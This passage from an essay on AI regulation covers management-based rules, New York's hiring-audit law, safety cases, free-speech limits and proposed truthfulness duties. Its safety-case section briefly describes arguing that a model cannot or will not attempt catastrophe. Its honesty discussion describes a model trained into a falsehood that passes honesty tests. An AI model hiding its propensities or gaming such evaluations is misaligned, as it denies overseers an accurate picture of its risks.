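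Performance standards can lead to disputes about who caused a result. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Department of Agriculture's limits on *Salmonella* in meat exceeded the department's powers, because they partly measured contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI supplier that bought its model from another company could similarly argue that the error about citalopram was there when the model arrived. The court was interpreting a statute about meat, so its ruling would not decide an AI case, but legislators who write a performance standard for AI should expect the same dispute.

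The legal advantage shrinks when the procedural duty is vague. Coglianese and Lazer compare two American rules on chemicals. Massachusetts asks firms for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic substances, and two inspectors might disagree about what effort is reasonable. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists eight topics that a plant's written instructions must cover, from starting up to inspecting equipment, so an inspector can check the document against the list. However, precise rules take away some of the flexibility that made management-based regulation attractive. The EU's duty to reduce risk until what remains is "acceptable" is closer to the Massachusetts rule, and a developer could contest it for much the same reasons it could contest a finding about a model's beliefs.

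### Why firms may prefer not to look

A firm that searches for hazards may find some that are expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which costs C. If it plans, it learns M, its net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. P₁ is the penalty it expects for not planning at all, and P₂ the penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The firm will carry out its plan if

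M > −P₂

and it will make a plan in the first place if

E(M) − C > −P₁

where E(M) is the payoff that it expects from the second stage, including anything the regulator might force it to do.

In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that saves it $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000 and the firm will plan if that costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a hazard which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to remove. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. If planning itself costs $50,000, the firm will do it only if it expects to lose more than $150,000 by refusing. A fine of $1.5 million would not be enough if the chance of getting caught were 5%, because the expected penalty would be $75,000.

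AI developers look for risks largely by testing. A company that fears having to retrain an expensive model has a reason to test it lightly, which produces a reassuring risk file. Coglianese and Lazer write that when firms don't already want to plan and act on their plans, management-based regulation works only if the government can monitor the planning, its execution, or both.

### Evidence from food and chemicals

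American meat and poultry plants began operating under mandatory safety plans in the late 1990s. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Agriculture Department then found *Salmonella* in its samples 10% to 60% less often than before, depending on the product. Illness from the seven main bacteria that health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and the department had also introduced limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and was testing for both, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the plans.

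Regulators of high-hazard industries tend to combine management rules with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk, according to a 2018 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Evidence that the combination works is therefore easier to find than evidence that management rules work alone.

Compliance with the planning rules was poor. When the Agriculture Department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their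 areas. The FDA, which regulates fish, visited each processor once a year. In about half the visits, the production line the inspector had come to see wasn't running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork.

*Salmonella* declined while most of the plants reviewed were breaking the planning rules. Perhaps even an incomplete plan makes a plant cleaner. Or the bacterial limits may have caused most of the decline, in which case the food regime is better evidence for performance standards than for management-based regulation.

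Pollution laws provide a clearer test because, in the 1990s, 14 states began to require factories to plan how to control their toxic chemicals while other states did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in the two groups of states. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable plants.

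The Massachusetts law did not require factories to carry out their plans, but in one survey about 80% of the facilities reported acting on at least some of the ideas in them. This supports the claim that some firms will reduce harm voluntarily once the law requires them to look for ways to do it.

Bennear's comparison accounts for constant differences between states, but it can't so easily rule out that the 14 states became stricter about pollution in other ways at the same time. The factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention plans, cautions that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Part of the measured effect could therefore come from changes in reporting rather than in pollution.

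Other programmes achieved less. Coglianese and Nash reviewed Bennear's work and three other studies, and found effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one voluntary EPA programme, about 300 metal-finishing firms had lower environmental impacts than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Although Coglianese is the leading advocate of management-based strategies, he and Nash recommend them as a supplement, and consider the results too small and unreliable for them to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

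This record is also hard to apply to AI. Researchers could judge the planning laws because they had a separate measure of results, in pounds of chemicals or positive samples of meat. They have no comparable measure of the false or harmful output that people get from language models. If a government relies on process rules because it can't measure AI's results, it will also struggle to find out whether the rules work.

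### Ritual, symbols and numbers

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known criticism of process audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He describes how British auditors began checking organisations' own systems of control because the organisations were too complex to examine directly. An audit can then become a ritual that reassures the public but provides little evidence about the quality of the work.

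Power describes two ways this goes wrong. In some organisations, the audit is separate from the real work. An AI company's compliance staff, for example, might maintain a risk file that nobody who trains the models ever reads. In other organisations, staff shape their work around the audit. Engineers might train a model to do well on the tests in the file and neglect the faults that those tests miss.

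Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, cite a study of British industrial sites that fits the criticism closely. Sites with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained more of their workers than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most studies in the review are more favourable. American facilities certified to the international standard ISO 14001, for instance, tended to cut harmful air emissions more than others did. But many firms in these studies adopted their systems voluntarily, and such firms may already have cared more about pollution. The wood-products company Louisiana-Pacific adopted its system after the EPA took it to court, and the court case may have changed its behaviour more than the system did.

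Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, made a related argument about discrimination in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not specify much of what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, only some of which changed how they treated people. Over the following decades, judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define compliance for the courts.

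In Edelman's account, the legal advantage of process rules is also a danger. A company can prove in court that it has a procedure, and the court may then not examine the result. Texas law already gives a defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance. This gives companies a good reason to review their systems, but it could also protect a company whose review was superficial.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, objects to the idea of risk itself. Kaminski argues that risk regulation works best on harms that people can count and poorly on others. It also tends to assume that a technology will be used and to focus only on fixing it. And it can disguise a political choice as a technical one. If a hospital tolerates one wrong dose in a thousand answers, it is deciding how much danger patients must accept for a cheaper service,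 even though the figure looks like an engineering standard.

On this account, a company's risk file is more likely to include wrong doses, which staff can count, than a slight tendency to favour the company's own products. A content audit would have the same problem, because it also needs something to score.

Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions", and say that management-based rules need audits for that reason. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that an auditor whom the firm selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. Proposals for licensed private regulators are meant to address this weakness.

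### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 combines several of these ideas. Since July 2023, it has required bias audits of software that helps employers hire or promote people. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's consumer and worker protection department, says that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

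The audit measures results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how it scores them, and turns these rates into impact ratios. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might breach other laws.

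The city therefore measures output but relies on publicity to improve it. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure rules as an elementary form of management-based regulation if the rules are meant to make managers pay attention to a problem. By that definition, the law is a partial test of their approach, although it doesn't require employers to plan for risk.

*Null Compliance (2024)* covers the first months. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

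The researchers do not accuse the others of breaking the law, because the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people, so two companies using identical software could have different duties. An employer with no audit on its website might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have seen its audit results and kept them private. The public cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

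Employers had little reason to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a lawsuit prompted by a bad ratio could cost far more. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may not have published them. Because of how the city designed the law, nobody outside the companies can tell which. This is the problem in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where a firm that expects bad news and has little fear of a penalty will avoid looking for it or reporting it.

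The state later examined how well the city had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published the findings in December 2025, and 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, reproduced the announcement. His office found that the city's department had trouble identifying violations, especially when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, and that it handled complaints inadequately.

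*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives figures from the review. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software has screened them. The auditors also called the city's helpline 12 times to ask about the law, and staff directed only three of the calls correctly. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures and more checks on its own initiative.

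The law's problems lay in who decided which tools to audit, who had to publish, and who checked, rather than in its central calculation, which is simple. A law requiring audits of a model's beliefs would have the same problems if developers could decide for themselves whether it covered them.

A defender of management-based regulation could fairly reply that New York left out the inspections the theory calls for. But most of the meat plants under review were in violation even though they had inspectors on site. Inspectors also need the skill to recognise a bad plan, and in New York the state's auditors found many more problems than the city's staff did in the same companies.

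### Safety cases

Another reply to the critics is to require developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants. They extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to satisfy the safety regulator before a platform can run.

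In a safety case, the hospital chatbot's supplier would have to defend a claim, such as that the chatbot will not give patients a dangerous dose. The supplier might report that it had checked the answers for every drug the hospital stocks against the current label, wording each question several ways, and that the software gives no doses for unchecked drugs. A reviewer could then ask when the supplier last updated the labels, or whether the tests included patients over 60. A single answer of 60 mg for citalopram would refute the claim, but an ordinary risk file would still look complete.

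Safety cases can make a process rule depend on what a model says and, for the most advanced models, perhaps on what it values. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could offer: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The developer could also rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. Inability becomes harder to argue as models become more capable. A developer that argues instead that its model can be trusted is making a claim about the model's propensities, and would need the kind of evidence that a content audit gathers.

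OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. This approach ties decisions about a model to an argument from evidence, which goes further than keeping records. But OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, and its policy gives no regulator the right to reject an unconvincing case.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the fire hazard but did not. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI company that has already announced a release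 date might be tempted to assume its model is safe and treat the safety case the same way.

A regulator with enough money and staff could guard against this by approving each safety case in advance. Coglianese and Lazer observe that Canada approves fish processors' safety plans before they take effect, while the FDA, which has fewer resources for the task, checks plans afterwards. They add that advance approval becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an agency with expert staff could plausibly review every safety case before release. It could hardly do the same for every hospital chatbot, where checking the chatbot's answers against drug labels would be cheaper than studying each supplier's argument.

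## The view that governments should not judge what models say

Checking a chatbot's answers against drug labels would be cheap, but a government official would have to decide which answers are correct. Many American lawyers and civil-liberties groups object to that. Their view is compatible with rules on testing and record-keeping, but not with officials grading the answers. Their case rests partly on the US Constitution and partly on the worry that officials in any country are sometimes wrong.

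### Two kinds of rule under the First Amendment

The First Amendment forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts presume that a law is invalid if it is content-based, meaning that it depends on what a speaker says. To save such a law, the government must show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's rules on street signs because they let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church's services. Courts are even more hostile to rules that favour one opinion over another.

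A rule that applies regardless of the message faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. The rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, as a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts does. Ordinary business rules, such as a duty to keep accounts, need only a rational purpose. A duty to test a model and keep the results is therefore much more likely to survive a court challenge than a duty to make the model give approved answers. This gives American legislators a reason to prefer process rules even if content rules would work better.

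Reporting rules can fail under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. A law that made AI developers publish their definition of misinformation could fail for the same reason.

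The First Amendment can protect false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning, but none of them accepted that falsity alone removes that protection. A general legal duty of truthfulness for models would have to be reconciled with that ruling.

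### Whose speech is at stake

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone who invokes the First Amendment to protect its output has to identify a person or company whose rights are at stake.

The developer may be the speaker, since it selects the training text, rates the outputs and decides how the model should handle sensitive subjects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer that trains its model to present both sides of the abortion debate makes a similar choice. But nobody at the hospital's supplier chose to tell patients that they could take 60 mg of citalopram, so the comparison fits deliberate values better than accidental errors. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still expresses itself once it hands such judgments to an AI tool. At a Congressional Internet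 Caucus Academy panel (2026), Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that some of what developers do is expressive but that no extreme answer is right.

Users also express their own opinions with a model's help, for example when drafting a letter to a newspaper. A rule that stops the model from making the letter's argument restricts the user as well.

The public also has a right to receive information. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it violated the rights of the American addressees, and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any. In a 1976 case from Virginia, consumers won the right to see prescription drug prices in advertisements, but the Court said states could still ban false or misleading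 advertisements. On that reasoning, a patient has a right to receive information about medicines from a chatbot, but that right gives little protection to incorrect information, such as a wrong dose.

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, rejects the whole approach. It argues that a model's output is not speech because it comes from statistical methods and lacks human intent. The propaganda in *Lamont* did have human authors. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, replies that the output is speech and that the alternative, letting the government determine what a model may say, is clearly worse. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. Like chatbots, video games are interactive,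 but game designers write the script.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies and later cases

The best-known ruling on the question came from a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a ruling for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive speech. Courthouse News reports that the developer cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons.

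On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage", and wrote that the company had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech if it could show that the output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in it.

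Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) criticises nearly every step of the judge's reasoning. Goldman, a law professor, considers it obvious that strings of words are speech and thinks the judge should have asked who the speaker was. He also argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says. This second objection is convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, where the alleged defect is largely in the words, but not for a missing age check. Goldman also thought that courts could not compel age checks, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, which weakens that point.

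Civil-liberties groups supported an immediate appeal to a higher court in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE's brief argued that the judge had overlooked many of the people whose rights were at stake. The parties settled in early 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view and binds no other court.

The same argument has come up in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Minnesota, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is challenging a ban on tools that make fake nude images of people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns the tools but considers the law far too broad. In August, Constantin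 (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department had sided with xAI and that a judge was considering an injunction.

### The federal order on "truthful outputs"

In December 2025 President Trump used a version of the free-speech argument against the states. His executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. Its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it suggested might force models to produce false results.

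The dispute is partly about what counts as a truthful output. Suppose a hiring model predicts, from a company's past records, that women will leave sooner than men. The prediction may describe the records accurately and still be wrong about the woman who is applying. If Colorado stops an employer from acting on it, the prediction's accuracy alone doesn't settle whether the state has suppressed a true result, as the order's supporters could argue, or has only banned a use of it, as the state could argue.

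The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. The FTC announced a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, almost four months late. It took comments until the end of that month and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

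Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory that AI companies lead customers to expect output that serves the customer's aims as accurately as the technology allows. On this theory, a company that secretly steers its model towards another aim, such as an ideology, deceives its customers, even if it did so to comply with state law. The company could avoid liability with a prominent and lasting disclosure. Ordinary errors don't count as deception, but a company may not mislead people about how often they occur. The policy would therefore not cover the citalopram answer, or a model's bias towards its own maker if that bias arose by accident.

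The critics include groups that seldom agree. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in arguing that the FTC would become the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that vague terms would let it pressure developers informally. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state laws raise free-speech problems but warns that letting federal regulators decide what is accurate would raise them too. Fentonmiller (2026) points out that the draft identifies no false advertisement or deceived customer.

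Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to respond that misleading commercial statements have no First Amendment protection. That argument would work if a company advertised a politically neutral model and its emails showed that it had trained the model to favour a party. The FTC could then prove the deception without deciding which party was right. The argument is much weaker if the agency has to infer both the promise and the distortion from the model's output, because the agency would need its own view of what an undistorted answer looks like. The FTC's power to override state law is also limited, as Jung (2026) argued in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* before the draft appeared.

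### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs and mortgages. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later, but based its claim on equal protection, not free speech.

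Colorado has a good reply in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, because the law regulates hiring and affects speech only incidentally. A score that ranks mortgage applicants is closer to the lender's decision than to an essay. xAI could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. The company's argument would be stronger if it showed that it can't correct the scores without changing what Grok tells people about politics.

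No court has ruled on this. All sides asked for a pause in April, and the legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the changes may make some or all of the claims moot. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new version too.

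### Official error and a single standard

The worry about official judgment doesn't depend on the First Amendment. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be mistaken. In 2010 the official label for citalopram allowed doses above 40 mg, so an auditor using it would have failed a chatbot that refused to exceed 40 mg. The FDA adopted that limit a year later. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and later changed its position. A developer facing fines for contradicting official advice would have had to train its model to repeat these mistakes.

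However, officials can make mistakes and still be more reliable than a model. The models that Vladika and colleagues tested often gave outdated verdicts, whereas the FDA corrected its label. A standard for drug doses that anyone can challenge with evidence would probably prevent more errors than it caused.

Many other questions have no official answer that regulators could use. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and no measurement can settle whether abortion is wrong. An official answer to such questions would tend to be the current government's answer. The White House's plan to remove climate change and misinformation from NIST's framework shows how quickly official guidance can change after an election. Fines could also lead developers to make their models refuse such questions, which would leave users with less information.

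When a single standard is wrong, every model that follows it is also wrong. Suppose ten models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently. All ten will be wrong on about one question in ten million, so when any model is wrong, a user who compares them will almost always see a disagreement. If all ten instead follow an official standard that is wrong 2% of the time, each model will make a tenth as many errors, but all ten will be wrong on one question in fifty. Real models learn from much the same text, so their errors are far from independent and the loss would be smaller than in this example. Still, competing developers can disagree, and a binding standard would remove that check.

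### Fraud, defamation and tests of conduct

Governments already judge some statements. Courts punish fraud, defamation and false advertising. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should also hold AI companies accountable for the harm their chatbots do. Existing laws on false statements are narrower than a general standard of truth. A person who sues for defamation has to prove that a particular statement was false and damaging, and that the publisher was at fault.

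Fault is hard to prove when no person wrote the words. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a libel claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who saw the output did not believe it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes how his argument that Google was at fault draws on statements its own chatbot allegedly produced about the company. Those statements are weak evidence, because the model would have generated them in the same way as the allegedly libelous ones.

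Older cases suggest that courts could treat a wrong drug dose differently from a wrong opinion. In 1991 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it treated aeronautical charts, which pilots use like a compass, as different, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A chatbot that a hospital offers for questions about medicines resembles the chart more than the encyclopedia. Few judges would also deny that a rule requiring its doses to match the current label would serve a compelling interest.

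Auditors can learn much of what they might want to know about a model without the government deciding which answers are correct. Betley and colleagues could detect a bias by changing only the name of an AI company in a question, without deciding whether the AI bubble would pop. An auditor can similarly check whether an agent breaks into other people's computers. Hacking is conduct, so a law against it doesn't regulate speech just because a language model wrote the commands.

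The free-speech argument therefore applies mainly to binding official answers to contested political, moral or scientific questions. It holds for these even if the courts eventually decide that model output is not speech, because officials could still be wrong and models would still be made to give the same answers. It gives much less reason to object to checks on doses in a medical product, or on what a model does.

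This view also leaves private auditors free to mark a model on any subject, since the First Amendment restricts only governments. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A state that refused to license models because a private auditor gave their political opinions poor marks would face the same objection as if it had marked the answers itself.

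## The view that the law should require models to be truthful

Most lawsuits over false statements begin only after somebody has been hurt. Some scholars want the law to hold developers responsible for false output before then, even if nobody can prove harm. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) would penalise falsehoods that an AI system could reasonably have avoided. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about small errors and omissions that mislead many people over the years.

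### Truthfulness and honesty

In ordinary speech the two words mean much the same, but Evans and colleagues separate them. A truthful system states only what is true, and an honest one states only what it believes. For every statement S:

Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

If the hospital's chatbot believes the old 60 mg limit for citalopram still applies and tells a patient so, it is honest but not truthful. It is neither honest nor truthful if it tells the patient 60 mg but uses the current limit of 40 mg to work out how many tablets the patient needs.

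An auditor needs the current drug label to check whether the chatbot is truthful. Checking whether it is honest doesn't require the label, but the auditor would have to find out what the model believes, either through indirect tests such as the tablet count or by examining its internal activity.

Evans and colleagues prefer to regulate truthfulness, largely because an auditor can check it without settling what it means for a model to believe something. They also see ways around a law that required only honesty. A developer could build a model whose beliefs nobody can read. A product made of many models might produce a falsehood even though no single model contradicted its own beliefs, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that colleagues know is untrue. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could also lead a model to believe the falsehood.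 For example, a drug company's sales chatbot might come to believe that its product has no side effects and would then pass every honesty test.

Researchers have since begun to measure honesty when a model is under pressure to lie, so it may be easier to determine what a model believes than it seemed in 2021. But better measurement would not help with the sales chatbot, because its statements match its beliefs.

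### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The ban would apply regardless of what the developer intended or whether the statement harmed the listener. They think the law can be stricter with AI than with people because evaluators can record and check a model's statements more easily than a person's, and because a ban would not take away anyone's own freedom to speak.

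An evaluator would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, taking into account how confidently the system made it. For citalopram, checking the label is enough. The evaluator would then ask whether an AI system could have avoided the error, for example by comparing the answer with those of similar systems. If most medical chatbots give the limit as 40 mg, an answer of 60 mg is negligent.

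That comparison fails if all the systems make the same mistake. Evaluators could then train their own benchmark systems and call a statement negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score its accuracy below a set threshold. The threshold could rise as the technology improves.

This test protects developers from being judged in hindsight. An answer of 60 mg in July 2011 would not have been negligent, because the FDA did not issue its warning until August. But a system has to take account of information it could easily obtain, and the developer is responsible for information it should have supplied. The hospital's supplier could not excuse an old dose on the grounds that the model's training text ended before the label changed, since the new label is public.

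Evaluators could certify a system before release, adjudicate complaints about particular statements afterwards, or both. Certification takes a lot of testing. If a system produces a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 conversations, evaluators need several thousand realistic conversations to estimate that rate. Adjudication starts from real conversations, so a pharmacist could report the citalopram answer even if the model's average score was excellent.

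To keep a serious falsehood from disappearing in an average, Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each statement by

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a larger *a* puts more weight on serious falsehoods. If *a* is 1, two half-true statements with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, it takes eight. Evaluators could also ask follow-up questions about each error they find, to see whether the system corrects itself or produces more falsehoods to defend the first.

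### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues call their target "careless speech", meaning text that answers a factual question, that an ordinary user would take as authoritative, and that has at least one of seven faults. The text may contain factual errors, rely on a single school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, lack references, cite sources that don't support it, or summarise its sources wrongly.

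Careless speech covers more than negligent falsehoods. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of citalopram without giving an age, and it answers 40 mg. The answer is correct for most adults, so it would probably pass the test that Evans and colleagues propose, which almost never requires a system to volunteer information. It is still careless speech, because it omits the 20 mg limit for patients over 60. Evans and colleagues considered a broader standard that would also require systems to be clear, informative and not misleading, but thought it too vague to enforce fairly.

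Wachter and colleagues worry more about mistakes that only an expert would notice than about obvious fabrications. Each mistake misinforms the people who read it, and the damage to society accumulates. Models also tend to repeat what is most common in their training text, so minority views may gradually disappear from accounts of history or science. Later models then train on that output, which makes the problem worse.

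They searched EU law for a duty to be truthful and found only limited ones, which apply to groups such as researchers, advertisers and archives. The EU AI Act requires chatbots to carry a notice, but users can't tell from it whether an answer is right. The EU's revised product-liability rules cover software, but they provide compensation for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a slow decline in public knowledge. The Commission has since withdrawn a separate proposed directive on AI liability, which would have required claimants to prove fault, causation and damage.

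The precedent Wachter and colleagues find most promising is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions linking a businessman's name with fraud and Scientology. They would go further and create a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through "open, democratic processes", and draw on a wider range of sources. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) adds that developers should build in fact checking and confidence scores.

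The German ruling is a weak basis for such a broad duty. The court made Google responsible only once the company knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights, and careless speech often has no victim who could complain. Wachter and colleagues also accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. A regulator could still enforce some parts of the duty, for instance by checking whether a model's references exist and support its claims, but "representative sources" would be much harder to define.

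### Data-protection complaints

European law already covers some false output from models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct mistakes. A complainant has to show that the data concern an identifiable person and are wrong, but not that the company meant harm or that anyone believed the statement. Regulators can order the company to correct or delete the data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its global turnover, whichever is higher.

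noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested the rule on ChatGPT. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI answered that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

A second complaint followed in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* argues that this mixture of real and false details clearly breaks the GDPR. The group asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and improve the model.

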